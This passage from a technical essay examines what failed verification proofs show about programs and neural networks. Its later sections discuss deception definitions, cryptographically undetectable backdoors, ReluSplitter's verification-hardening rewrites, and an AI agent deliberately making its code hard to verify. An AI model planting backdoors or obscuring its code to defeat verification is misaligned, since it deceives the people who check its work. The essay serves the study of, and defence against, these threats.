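| The invariant was trivial, such as a simple limit on a variable | 9 |
| The invariant was wrong | 7 |
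| The invariant was correct, but the property itself was false | 6 |
| The invariant was strong, but the verifier still ran out of time | 5 |

All 50 attempts timed out, although the property was false in at least six cases and the suggested invariant was wrong in only seven. More time helped up to a point. With invariants from GPT-5.2, the best model tested, the verifier settled 710 programs within 500 seconds each, 761 within 1,200 seconds and 763 within 1,800. Newer models may suggest better invariants, but a timeout would still not show why a proof failed.

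### Why neural networks are different

Huang and Meyer's view may not carry over to neural networks. Every proof attempt in their experiment took less than a second, so none failed for lack of time. Network verifiers, however, often run out of time on true properties. In the 2026 competition, PyRAT proved 396 fewer properties than α,β-CROWN. If α,β-CROWN's verdicts are right, PyRAT failed to prove at least that many true properties, all of which could be proved without changing the networks or specifications. Most of Manino and colleagues' runs on C versions of networks were also inconclusive.

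A programmer who writes a loop usually has a reason to think it works, and that reason can often become an invariant. But nobody chooses the weights of a trained network individually, so there may be no such reason to write down. The verifier then has to work out bounds for each unit without that help, and how well it does this depends on details of the network that don't affect the network's behaviour.

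### Making a network harder to verify without changing what it does

ReluSplitter, the rewriting tool behind one of the 2026 competition's benchmarks, demonstrates this. Li and Nguyen, who describe the tool in *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks* (2025), built it because many standard test problems had become too easy for current verifiers.

The method exploits the difference between ReLUs that can switch and those that can't. Suppose x₁ lies between 1 and 4, x₂ lies between 1 and 2, and a network contains the unit

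h = max(0, x₁ + x₂ + 1)

The sum lies between 3 and 7, so the unit is always on and a verifier can treat it as a plain linear formula. ReluSplitter picks a number inside that range, here 4.5, and replaces the unit with three others:

```
p = max(0,  x₁ + x₂ − 3.5)
q = max(0, −x₁ − x₂ + 3.5)
h = max(0,  p − q + 4.5)
```

At most one of p and q is above zero, and p − q always equals x₁ + x₂ − 3.5. Adding 4.5 gives x₁ + x₂ + 1, as before. For the input (1, 1), for example, p is 0 and q is 1.5, so h is 3 in both versions.

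However, p and q can each be on or off, depending on the input. When x₁ + x₂ is 3.5, both are 0 and h is 4.5. The linear relaxation from the worked example would let each be as high as 0.9375, so it would allow any h from about 3.56 to 5.44. A verifier has to split on these units to recover what the original formula gives directly. In Li and Nguyen's small example network, the change means that four ReLUs can switch on or off instead of two, which raises the number of on-off patterns from 4 to 16.

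To measure the effect, they started with problems that the verifiers could solve within one or two minutes and gave each rewritten version three times as long. They also made a control version of every network, with the same number of added units but settings chosen so that these units wouldn't switch. The table gives α,β-CROWN's running times as multiples of its time on the original network:

| Networks | Problems | Rewritten, mean | Rewritten, median | Rewritten, largest | Control, mean |
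|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 156 | 0.98 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.93 |
| Handwritten digits | 41 | 12.6 | 1.1 | 150 | 1.1 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 86 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 26 | 1.1 |
| CIFAR-10, with shortcut connections | 67 | 7.2 | 1.1 | 186 | 4.1 |

The medians are low because many problems were so easy that most of the running time went into starting the program and loading the network. Harder problems generally slowed down more, and some reached the time limit, so their full slowdown is unknown. On the two sets of CIFAR-10 networks, 55 rewritten problems timed out for α,β-CROWN or NeuralSAT. Li and Nguyen ran these again with 20 minutes each, and only seven were solved.

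The result depends on the verifier as well as the network. The rewriting hardly affected α,β-CROWN on ACAS Xu, while Marabou took 2.8 times as long on average. On the handwritten digits, NeuralSAT solved all 41 rewritten problems, nnenum failed on one, α,β-CROWN on three and Marabou on 13. The last row of the table is harder to interpret than the others, because α,β-CROWN also timed out on some of the control networks, even where it quickly solved both the original and rewritten versions.

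No verifier gave opposite verdicts on two versions of the same network. Li and Nguyen prove that the replacement is exact in real-number arithmetic, although rounding could cause tiny differences when a computer runs the two versions. A property can therefore go from "proved" to "timed out" solely because the program's form changed, while its behaviour stayed the same.

An engineer who found the three units above could merge them back into one and make the proof easier. Developers can also train a network so that fewer of its units switch. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018) points out that a network with 1,000 ReLUs, 100 of which need splitting, is probably much easier to verify than one with 200 that all need splitting. Unlike merging units, retraining produces a different function, so the developers have to check again that the network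 does its job.

### An order for the diagnosis

The cheapest checks come first, and each one narrows down the causes that remain.

1. **Replay any counterexample.** Check that the input meets the specification's conditions exactly, then run the actual program on it. Don't rely on the output that the verifier reports. Ladner and colleagues discarded the outputs in the competition's counterexample files and recomputed them, because some were missing or didn't match what the network returned. If the violation is real, decide whether to correct the program or the specification. If the program behaves correctly, the counterexample is spurious, like the input (1, 0) in the small network, and the fault lies in a contract, an invariant or the relaxation.

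2. **Search for a counterexample if the verifier gave none.** Try random inputs and an automated search. For a program that handles lists or files, limit their size so that the search can cover every path, as Petiot and colleagues did. An unsuccessful search doesn't prove the property. The networks of Zhou and colleagues contain planted violations that strong searches missed.

3. **Strengthen invariants and contracts.** Look at the exact statement that the prover couldn't establish, since it may name the missing condition, as it did for the flour on the shelf. Then test a proposed invariant with two separate questions, which Wei and colleagues run in parallel. Can the verifier prove the invariant? Does the property follow if the verifier assumes the invariant? If the second attempt produces a genuine violation, the property is false, even if the first question is still open. If the invariant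 is true but the property doesn't follow from it, look for a stronger one.

4. **Split further.** As before, the number of inputs decides whether to divide the input region or split on the ReLUs, and *PREMAP* (2024) reports the same pattern. Watch the calculated limit as the splitting proceeds. If it keeps moving towards the value the property requires, a longer run may succeed. If it has stopped improving, more time alone is unlikely to help.

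5. **Change the tool or the representation.** First confirm that the tool supports every operation in the program and every condition in the specification. Then run it on a similar problem with a known answer, which can reveal a fault in the tool itself. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* describes a way to construct networks that are robust by design, and these exposed a bug and several problems with numerical tolerances in popular verifiers. If the tool works as expected, try one that uses a different method, or rewrite the program in an equivalent form with fewer units that can switch.

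6. **Try to prove the negation.** If the property says that every input gives an allowed output, its negation says that some input doesn't. The usual way to prove this is to find the input, but a mathematical argument can sometimes show that one exists without identifying it, like the earlier counting argument about file compression. If this attempt fails too, the verdict remains "unknown", and the engineer should record which methods and time limits were tried. For a few programs, such as the Turing machines whose behaviour standard set theory can't settle, neither attempt can succeed without stronger axioms.

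## What a failed proof says about the program's behaviour

If a verifier returns "refuted" and its counterexample works on the real program, the program breaks the property, and no further evidence can change that. However, one bad input out of 10⁴⁸ is enough to make a property false. As Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022) point out in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, a yes-or-no verdict about the worst case doesn't show what percentage of inputs go wrong.

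An "unknown" verdict does not show whether the property holds, but it can still change how likely the property is to be false. The change depends on how often the verifier fails on true properties and how good the search for counterexamples was.

### The chance that the property is false

Suppose an engineer runs a sound verifier on 1,000 properties, of which 100 are false, and it fails to prove half of the true ones. The verifier proves 450 of the 900 true properties and none of the false ones. Of the 550 unproved properties, 100, or 18%, are false.

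In general, let p be the chance that the property is false before the attempt. Let f be the false-failure rate, the chance that the verifier fails to prove a property that in fact holds. After a failed proof, the chance that the property is false is

p / (p + (1 − p) · f)

With p = 0.1, three different verifiers would give these results for the 1,000 properties:

| False-failure rate f | Proved | Not proved | Chance that an unproved property is false |
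|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 855 | 145 | 69% |
| 0.5 | 450 | 550 | 18% |
| 1 | 0 | 1,000 | 10% |

A failed proof is alarming only if the verifier nearly always succeeds on true properties. The verifier in the last row never proves anything, so its failure leaves the chance that the property is false at 10%.

### When a search finds no counterexample either

Most verifiers also look for counterexamples, and an "unknown" then means that both the proof and the search failed. Let m be the miss rate, the chance that the search finds no counterexample although one exists. The formula becomes

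p · m / (p · m + (1 − p) · f)

With m = 0.1, the search finds counterexamples to 90 of the 100 false properties and misses the other ten. If f = 0.5, there are also 450 true properties without a proof. Only ten of these 460 open cases are false, or about 2%, compared with 10% of all the properties, so an "unknown" result makes it more likely that the property holds. This happens whenever m is smaller than f. If m is larger than f, an "unknown" makes the property less likely to hold, and if they are equal, the probability stays the same.

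The small network with two ReLUs, whose output y is never more than 2, gives an exact example. Suppose someone picks a limit at random between 0 and 4 and asks whether y always stays at or below it. The property is false for limits below 2, so p is 0.5. The first linear relaxation proves only that y is at most 3, so it fails to prove the true limits between 2 and 3, and f is also 0.5. If the search tries only the input (0.5, 0), where y is 1, it misses the false limits between 1 and 2, so m is 0.5 and an "unknown" leaves the chance that the property is false at 50%. If the search also tries (1, 0), where y is 2, it refutes every false limit, so every remaining "unknown" is a true property.

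An attempt like this also bounds the program's maximum output. The highest output found is 2 and the proved upper limit is 3, so the real maximum lies between them. Reporting both numbers is more informative than reporting only the verdict, because they show the range in which a violation could still occur.

### Estimating the rates from competition results

The 2026 competition offers some data on f and m, because tools of very different strength ran on the same problems. α,β-CROWN proved 1,982 properties and refuted 1,182. SuperSimple, the deliberately basic verifier, proved 544 and refuted 1,007. α,β-CROWN therefore proved 1,438 more and refuted 175 more, which suggests that about 89% of the properties that only the stronger tool settled were true.

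This is a rough figure. It compares totals, so any property that only SuperSimple settled would distort it, and SuperSimple has no results for eight of the 24 benchmarks. The separate results that Ladner and colleagues give for each benchmark allow a fairer comparison. On the 16 benchmarks where SuperSimple settled anything, the differences are 1,063 true properties and 80 false ones, or 93% true. But the benchmarks vary enormously, as these four show (α,β-CROWN's verdicts determine which properties count as true or false):

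| Benchmark | True properties SuperSimple didn't prove | False properties it didn't refute | Share of these that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 257 of 418 | 0 of 662 | 0% |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 127 of 127 | 0 of 33 | 0% |
| ACAS Xu | 85 of 139 | 9 of 47 | 10% |
| Planted counterexamples | 3 of 14 | 45 of 45 | 94% |

The stronger tool settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems, so the comparison is complete. A quarter of the properties are false. SuperSimple's false-failure rate is 61% and its miss rate is 19%, so by the formula, an "unknown" from SuperSimple lowers the chance that a property is false from 25% to 10%. The rates vary between properties within this benchmark. Property 1 holds for all 45 networks, but SuperSimple didn't prove it for any of them, so its failures on this property were useless as evidence.

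In the benchmark with planted counterexamples, by contrast, an "unknown" was a strong sign that the property was false. SuperSimple proved most of the true properties but found none of the violations, because the designers had chosen violations that standard searches miss.

The designers' choice of problems also affects the rates. For CIFAR-100, they removed every problem that simple bound propagation could prove, which is why SuperSimple failed on all the true properties. They kept some problems with known counterexamples, about 18% of the total, to expose unsound tools. An engineer with an ordinary set of properties would see different rates.

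### Timeouts and accuracy under attack

In the run of 60,000 robustness problems, α,β-CROWN timed out on 2,994 (4.99%). This run involved less selection because it used all 10,000 test images for each of six classifiers. Certified accuracy counts only images with a proof, so it is a lower limit on the share of images for which the network is robust. Researchers often compare it with an upper limit called accuracy under attack, which is the share of images that the network labels correctly and for which a search finds no counterexample.

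In this run, α,β-CROWN refuted every property that it neither proved nor timed out on. Adding the timeouts to the certified accuracy therefore gives the accuracy under its own attack:

| Classifier | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Highest possible f |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, standard width | 66.04% | 72.62% | 9% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, wide | 60.28% | 74.61% | 19% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, standard width | 35.49% | 36.83% | 4% |
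| CIFAR-10, 8/255, wide | 34.60% | 35.92% | 4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255, standard width | 27.81% | 30.17% | 8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255, wide | 28.35% | 32.36% | 12% |

The last column shows what f would be if every property that timed out were true. Even then, α,β-CROWN would have proved at least 81% of the true properties for each classifier.

Certified accuracy can mislead. Of the two classifiers trained for changes of 2/255, the wide one has the lower certified accuracy but the higher accuracy under attack. We can't tell which is more robust, because the difference between them is smaller than the number of open cases.

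We also can't tell from the run how many of the 2,994 open properties are true. A low f makes a timeout more worrying, but the search's miss rate may also be low, and only the ratio of the two matters. To estimate that ratio, someone would have to settle a sample of the timeouts with more time or a better tool.

The vision transformer benchmark gives a hint of what to expect when a thorough search finds no counterexample. Its designers removed every problem for which a search with 1,000 restarts of 100 steps found one. Of the 200 problems they kept, α,β-CROWN proved 123 and refuted none. The properties in the other 77 are probably mostly true too, but they may not resemble the 123. Properties that barely hold are the hardest to prove, and properties that barely fail are the hardest to refute, so both tend to stay unresolved.

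### Choosing p, f and m for a new program

The best way to estimate f is to run the same verifier, with the same time limit, on similar properties that a slower or stronger tool has already proved. A small sample gives only a rough estimate. If the verifier fails on three of 20 true properties, the best estimate of f is 15%, but f could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 38%. With p = 0.1, an unproved property would then have a 43% chance of being false, with a plausible range of 23% to 78%.

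An engineer can estimate m by planting violations in copies of the program and counting how many the search misses. This works only if the planted violations are about as hard to find as real ones.

Choosing p, the prior probability that the property is false, is harder. The share of false properties in a benchmark is a poor guide because its designers influence it. The competition's designer, for example, chose 50 logic puzzles with a solution and 50 without. Experience with similar programs is more useful. The effort to prove seL4, the verified kernel, correct exposed 144 defects that testing had missed, about one for every 60 lines of C. For the claim that a new program of several hundred lines has no defects, p is therefore close to 1, and a failed proof adds almost nothing. For a narrow claim about code that has worked for years, p may be far below 0.1.

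If the engineer has already lowered p because the program passed its tests, m has to be the chance that the new search misses a violation that those tests also missed. Otherwise the same evidence counts twice. After 1,000 restarts of one search, another 1,000 will probably add little evidence. A failed proof from a second verifier also adds little if it uses the same relaxation as the first, because the two will tend to fail on the same true properties. The miss rate also rises if someone deliberately hid the violation, which the next section covers.

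Whether the resulting probability is low enough depends on the harm a violation could do. A 2% chance that a property is false may be acceptable for a program that sorts holiday photographs but would be far too high for one that steers aircraft.

### Reasons for belief without a proof

Random testing can support a claim about how often a program fails. If a program passes N tests on inputs drawn at random from those it will receive in use, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/N, or about three in a million after a million tests. According to Ladner and colleagues, the verifier NNV has a broadly similar option for networks too large for its other methods, and it gives a probabilistic guarantee instead of a proof. Neither approach shows that no bad input exists, and both depend on the sample resembling real use.

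Mathematicians have long believed statements they couldn't prove. Franklin (2020), in *Bayesian perspectives on mathematical practice*, observes that they often speak of evidence that confirms a conjecture without proving it. Gowers (2023), in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, examines what makes such evidence convincing. One of his examples is Goldbach's conjecture that every even number greater than 4 is the sum of two odd primes. When he wrote, computers had confirmed it for every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸, but nobody had proved it.

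Gowers thinks these checks alone would make the conjecture only probable, because some patterns in number theory last a long time and then stop. For example, e raised to the power π√163 is

262537412640768743.99999999999925…

Someone who calculated only the first twelve decimal places would see nothing but nines and might conclude that the number is whole.

Better evidence for Goldbach's conjecture comes from a model that treats the primes as if they were random, subject to a few rules. The model predicts how many ways each even number can be written as a sum of two primes. For instance, even multiples of 3 should have about twice as many ways as other even numbers. The actual counts match these predictions closely. Such precise predictions could easily have failed, so their success is more convincing than a long list of even numbers that satisfy the conjecture.

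The same reasoning applies to programs. Suppose 1,000 tests of an ACAS Xu network all give a score below 1,500. These tests are stronger evidence for property 1 if the engineer also has a formula that accurately predicts all 1,000 scores from distance and speed.

A long unsuccessful search can be misleading without such a model. The Exponential Time Hypothesis rested mostly on such a search until AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it in October 2026.

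Gowers bases much of this confidence on a "no-miracle" principle that a surprising mathematical statement won't be true unless it is true for a reason. He restricts the principle to natural statements, which are roughly those that need few specific constants. A statement about an ACAS Xu network contains about 13,000 constants, the fitted weights, so it isn't clear that the principle applies.

### Heuristic arguments about neural networks

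The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies the theory of AI alignment, is betting that a similar principle holds for networks. A heuristic argument reaches a numerical estimate by assuming things without proof, often that certain quantities are independent. The earlier argument that Antihydra almost certainly runs forever is an example, because it treats even and odd values like coin flips.

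Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* explains how such an estimate differs from sampling. In its example, each whole number up to 2³⁰ has the value +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the goal is to estimate the average value. If 520 of 1,000 randomly chosen numbers have the value +1, sampling gives an estimate of 40/1,000, or 0.04, because it assumes that the other numbers are similar. The heuristic method assumes that both values are equally common and that one number's value gives no information about the others. The sample therefore provides information only about its own 1,000 numbers, and the estimate is 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004. The real average is very close to zero.

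ARC calls a method "mechanistic" if it never relies on the assumption that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. This matters for safety because a model could behave well in every test and badly elsewhere. ARC hopes to estimate the chance of a catastrophe too rare to appear in any test.

We can calculate the small network's average output from its weights alone. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent and follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Then a₁ and a₂ are also normally distributed, with variance 2. The averages of max(0, a₁) and max(0, a₂) are each 1/√π, so the average of y is 2/√π, or about 1.13. Estimating this by sampling with a typical error of 0.01 would take about 14,000 runs.

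In deeper networks, the numbers entering later layers no longer follow a bell curve exactly, so ARC's method tracks their averages, variances and further measures of their distribution, known as cumulants, from layer to layer. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) shows, in theory and in experiments, that this is substantially more efficient than sampling for wide networks with random weights. *Low probability estimation*, a talk about earlier work at ARC, reports that methods using a model's internals also estimate the chance of rare outputs better than simple sampling does.

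A trained network is harder to analyse because training creates structure that the independence assumptions ignore. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to record this structure as it forms and use it to correct the estimates. The plan depends on there being a structural reason whenever a network behaves in a way that a simple heuristic calculation makes very unlikely. ARC accepts that individual heuristic arguments can be wrong but maintains that a better argument then exists, which doesn't help an engineer who hasn't found it. ARC also admits that it doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of such structure, and says that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

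Critics also object that nobody has a formal language for heuristic arguments comparable to the one that lets a proof assistant check every step of a proof, so a wrong assumption may go unnoticed. They add that an estimate can be useless for a rare event if its error is larger than the event's probability. If the real chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion, an estimate accurate to one in a million can't distinguish it from zero.

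Another objection is that some behaviour has no explanation inside the network. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because those words appear together in its training text. Critics doubt that anyone can separate such facts from claims that do need an explanation, such as "this model behaves well when asked to". ARC proposes to learn facts about the data from samples, but never to rely on samples for facts about the model. It argues that training may have shaped the model to look good to its examiners, while nothing has shaped the outside world that way. ARC has so far done little concrete work on this part of the plan.

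## Whether a failed proof is evidence of concealment or intent

A failed proof can be evidence that a program violates a property. Some people also suspect that the builder, or even the program, is hiding something.

### Three different claims

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, use the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. Suppose the bank tries to prove that small changes to an application never change the decision, and the proof fails. People may then make any of these claims:

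- **Undiscovered behaviour:** some small change flips the decision, but nobody knows about it.
- **Concealment by the builder:** the company deliberately built in such a change, perhaps to sell it to applicants.
- **Concealment by the system:** the classifier itself hides the behaviour from the bank.

Undiscovered behaviour requires only one bad input. Concealment by the builder also requires a person who knows about that input and wants to keep it secret. The system itself could hide something only if it had something like a belief and an intention.

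In 2015 US regulators announced that Volkswagen diesel cars contained software that recognised emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and ran the emission controls fully only during a test. The software was a narrow program with fixed rules, and most people would attribute the concealment to Volkswagen's engineers.

### A formal definition of deception

Philosophers usually define deception as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) points out that this definition excludes honest errors, jokes and misleading someone by accident.

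In 2023 Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues proposed a formal version that refers only to behaviour. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) applies it to a small game. A signaller is strong with 90% probability and weak otherwise, and only the signaller knows which. The signaller either defends or retreats. The opponent, who wants to attack only a weak signaller, sees this and decides whether to attack. The signaller gets two points for not being attacked and one point for defending if strong or retreating if weak.

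The opponent's best strategy is to attack only if the signaller retreats. A weak signaller then has these options:

| Weak signaller's action | Opponent's response | Signaller's points |
|---|---|---|
| Retreat | attacks | 1 |
| Defend | doesn't attack | 2 |
| Retreat, if the opponent could never attack | doesn't attack | 3 |

A weak signaller therefore defends, and this meets all three conditions for deception:

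1. **The opponent has a false belief.** It acts as if it had seen that the signaller is strong, and it would have attacked if it had seen that the signaller is weak. By the definition, it believes that the signaller is strong.
2. **The signaller intentionally causes the opponent's decision.** If the opponent were certain not to attack, the weak signaller would retreat and get three points. It defends only to prevent the attack.
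3. **The signaller doesn't share the belief.** It would defend whether it was strong or weak, so it doesn't act on a belief that it is strong.

Sahbane and colleagues also wrote a program that checks a strategy for deception by going through every possible setting of the game. The check is sound and complete, so in a game this small, a computer can prove that a strategy is not deceptive. But the method needs a full model of the game and a fixed strategy for the opponent, and nobody has either for a chatbot and its users.

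A looser test is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which is to treat a system as a rational agent with beliefs and goals and see how well this predicts its behaviour. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) applies this to language models. On its account, a model has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief to it helps predict what it does.

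### Can a fixed program deceive?

Sahbane and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adapt its strategy if its actions affected the world differently. An ACAS Xu network wouldn't adapt, because it would give the same advisory for the same five numbers even if someone reversed the aircraft's controls.

The intentional stance gives a similar answer. Saying that the network wants to keep the aircraft apart may help predict an advisory, but saying that it wants to fool the examiner doesn't, because none of its five inputs describes an examiner. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) adds that a deceiver must privately keep an accurate picture of the facts while misleading someone else. Nothing suggests that such a network represents what its examiners know.

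The process that trained the network does adapt, however. In the game, the signaller's final strategy is a table with two entries, "strong: defend" and "weak: defend". The table is as fixed as any classifier, but training against an opponent who never attacks would have produced a different one. If that counts as adapting, a fixed program can deceive when its training rewarded misleading someone.

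Some researchers define deception without reference to intention. *AI Deception* (2025) counts any behaviour that causes false beliefs and benefits the system. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) calls an algorithm deceptive if it leads someone to accept a false statement that the algorithm doesn't itself act on. Volkswagen's software meets this definition, since it led examiners to accept that the cars were clean. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) warns against inferring too much from such cases, because deceptive behaviour can do harm without an intentionally deceptive mechanism behind it. Old poker computers, for example, harmed gamblers in this way.

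This disagreement has little bearing on failed proofs. Volkswagen's software could react to a test because a test runs the car. A verifier calculates limits from a network's weights, so the network can't react to the attempt, and whatever makes the proof difficult was already in the weights. An AI agent that writes software could deliberately make its code hard to verify, but then the question of intent concerns the agent, as the builder, rather than the code.

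### The chance of a backdoor after a failed proof

Suppose one program in 1,000 has a backdoor that breaks the property, and another 10% break it because of an ordinary defect. Of 100,000 programs, 100 have a backdoor, 10,000 have a defect, and the property holds for the remaining 89,900. A sound verifier can't prove the property for any of the 10,100 bad programs, and it also fails on some of the good ones, depending on its false-failure rate f:

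| f | Programs without a proof | Share with a backdoor | Share with an ordinary defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 14,595 | 0.7% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 55,050 | 0.2% | 18% |
| 1 | 100,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

Defects outnumber backdoors by 100 to one in every row because the verifier fails on both. Even a perfect verifier, with f = 0, would leave 10,100 programs without a proof, only 1% of them with a backdoor. A failed proof can be strong evidence that something is wrong with a program, but it doesn't show whether the fault is deliberate.

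A search for counterexamples can change this ratio, because it is more likely to find an ordinary defect than a violation that someone hid. Suppose the search finds 90% of the defects and none of the backdoors. With f = 0.05, that leaves 100 programs with a backdoor, 1,000 with a defect and 4,495 good ones, so the chance of a backdoor is 1.8%. With f = 0.5, the chance stays at about 0.2%, because the good programs without a proof far outnumber the rest.

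These figures hold only if the backdoor breaks the property in question. If it doesn't, the failed proof gives no information about the backdoor. The figure of one in 1,000 is itself an assumption, and it would be too low for a program from a supplier with a record of fraud.

### When a missing proof is suspicious

The calculation changes if the buyer requires the builder to supply the proof. Suppose honest builders can do so 99% of the time, after repairing any defects, and builders who have planted a backdoor never can. Of 100,000 programs, the 100 with a backdoor arrive without a proof, and so do 999 from honest builders. A missing proof therefore raises the chance of a backdoor from 0.1% to about 9%.

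The chance that a failed proof reflects concealment depends almost entirely on how often honest builders succeed. Suppose one builder in 1,000 is concealing something and can never deliver a proof. If honest builders delivered one half of the time, the chance that a builder who failed was concealing something would be 0.2%. If they delivered one 99.9% of the time, it would be about 50%. A success rate of 99% may be realistic for a short cryptographic routine, now that AI agents can write such proofs cheaply, but not for a vision transformer, because even the best verifier leaves many properties of these models unsettled.

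A dishonest builder might also supply a valid proof of a slightly different property that the backdoor doesn't break. If half of dishonest builders did this undetected, the chance that a builder with a missing proof is dishonest would fall from 9% to about 5%.

Courts use similar reasoning, known as adverse inference. If a company destroys relevant emails, or has them and doesn't produce them, a US civil court may let the jury assume that they would have harmed the company's case. The inference makes sense because the company had control over the emails and an innocent company would normally produce them. If nobody has found a proof, the developer has none to destroy or withhold, so the same inference is harder to justify.

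The law also limits this inference. Jurors in a US criminal trial may not draw it from the defendant's silence. In federal civil cases since 2015, before a court can tell jurors to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the party that lost them, it must find that the party intended to keep the other side from using them. That finding requires evidence beyond the missing records themselves.

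### Open programs without a proof, and proofs for backdoored programs

A program can be hard to prove things about even when nothing in it is hidden. The rules of Antihydra, the six-state Turing machine, fit on a few lines that anyone can read, and ReluSplitter makes networks harder to verify without changing what they compute.

A program can also have a backdoor even when a verifier has proved one of its properties. Suppose someone modifies an ACAS Xu network so that it gives a dangerous advisory whenever the ownship flies at exactly 812.25 feet per second. Property 1 covers only speeds of at least 1,145 feet per second, so a verifier could still prove it. The proof would be correct but give no information about the backdoor.

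Even a proof about the right inputs can miss a backdoor that depends on rounding, like the ones that Szász and colleagues built.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a builder can plant backdoors that nobody with realistic computing power can detect, provided that certain mathematical problems are hard. With a secret key, the company in their example could slightly alter any loan application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, so that the bank's classifier approves it. The guarantee depends on what the bank can examine:

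- If the bank can only run the classifier on inputs of its choice, the company can add a backdoor to any classifier. No efficient method will find even one input on which the altered version differs from the original.
- If the bank also has the weights and the training data, the guarantee covers only certain training methods, including one for ReLU networks with a single hidden layer. The company follows the method exactly but tampers with the random numbers it uses. No efficient method can then reliably tell the result from an honest network.

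The second guarantee implies that when a fast, sound verifier fails to prove local robustness at the distance the backdoor uses, the failure isn't evidence of a backdoor. A sound verifier can never prove robustness at that distance for a backdoored network, because every input has a close neighbour that gets the opposite answer. If a fast, sound verifier could often prove it for honest networks of this kind, its verdicts would help to identify the backdoored ones, which the theorem rules out. The verifier must therefore also fail on almost all the honest networks, so a failed proof is about equally likely with and without a backdoor.

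A verifier with unlimited time could still detect these backdoors. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) describes backdoors that even such a verifier could not reliably detect, in networks whose first layer compresses the input using fixed random weights. The builder can choose these weights so that adding a secret pattern to any input changes the input greatly but barely changes the first layer's output. The weights follow almost the same probability distribution as those in a network without a backdoor, so no algorithm, however powerful, can reliably tell the two networks apart.

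Honestly trained networks of this class also contain such patterns, but nobody knows an efficient way to find them, whereas a dishonest builder already knows one. A proof about the weights therefore can't show whether the builder is hiding something. A builder could also use the secret harmlessly, by revealing it to prove who trained the network.

Bogdanov and colleagues also report a weakness in one of the constructions from 2022. Someone without the key can efficiently find input changes that work better than the ones the key provides, so the key gives its owner no advantage, although the backdoor remains undetectable.

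### Do the cryptographic assumptions still hold?

Nobody has proved that the problems behind these theorems are hard. Such a proof would show that P differs from NP, which is an open question. The theorems therefore depend on unproven assumptions, several of which AI systems have recently tested.

The theorem that a backdoor can be added to any classifier depends on a secure digital signature scheme, a way of signing messages that others can check but not forge. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic wrote that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses don't affect the newer "post-quantum" standards of NIST, the US standards agency. The theorem needs only one secure scheme, so it can still hold if others are broken.

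One of the results for a bank that can see the weights relies on lattice problems, which concern regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic about a faster quantum algorithm for some of these problems. The algorithm is faster only for keys much larger than anyone uses. It lowered Anthropic's long-term confidence in "structured" lattices, whose extra regularities make encryption more efficient, but three other papers raised its confidence in unstructured lattices, which the backdoor theorem relies on.

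According to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), the attack would require a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe contains. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, one of the four people who proved the backdoor theorem, told NPR that the attack was "very, very theoretical".

The result for ReLU networks relies on the planted clique problem. Among a large number n of people, a coin toss for each pair decides whether they know each other. Someone then secretly chooses a small group and makes everyone in it know everyone else. The problem is to detect from the list of acquaintances whether such a group exists. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026) reports that, despite decades of work, no polynomial-time algorithm is known when the group is much smaller than √n. *Using the Planted Clique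 Conjecture for Cryptography* (2026) builds an encryption method on a version of the assumption that none exists.

All three assumptions still stood in early December 2026, but they could fail, as the Exponential Time Hypothesis did. If one failed, the theorem that depends on it would lose its support, and the backdoors the theorem describes might become detectable.

### Hidden behaviour that a proof can exclude

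These theorems don't prevent a proof that a particular kind of trigger is absent. In 1982 Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined noninterference for computers that handle secrets. A user without clearance must see the same outputs whatever secret data other people enter. The same idea can exclude triggers, as in this loan program:

```
def decide(income, amount, name):
    print_letter(name)
    return amount <= 4 * income
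```

The property is that the name never affects the decision:

for all incomes, amounts and names n₁ and n₂:
decide(income, amount, n₁) = decide(income, amount, n₂)

The proof is short, because `print_letter` only prints and the last line uses nothing but the income and the amount. Now suppose someone adds a backdoor before that line:

```
    if name == "Ada Quill": return True
```

The property is now false, so no sound verifier can prove it. The examiner doesn't have to guess the secret name, because the property covers every name. The property compares two runs of the program, whereas property 1 concerns only one. A verifier can make this comparison by joining two copies of the program into one and checking whether their outputs can differ.

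The proof for the original program rules out only triggers in the name. A dishonest programmer could instead make the program approve every loan of exactly $48,213. To prevent this in a neural network, the bank could round every amount down to a whole thousand before passing it to the network. The last three digits then can't affect the decision, whatever the network's weights are, but the company could still base a trigger on another part of the application.

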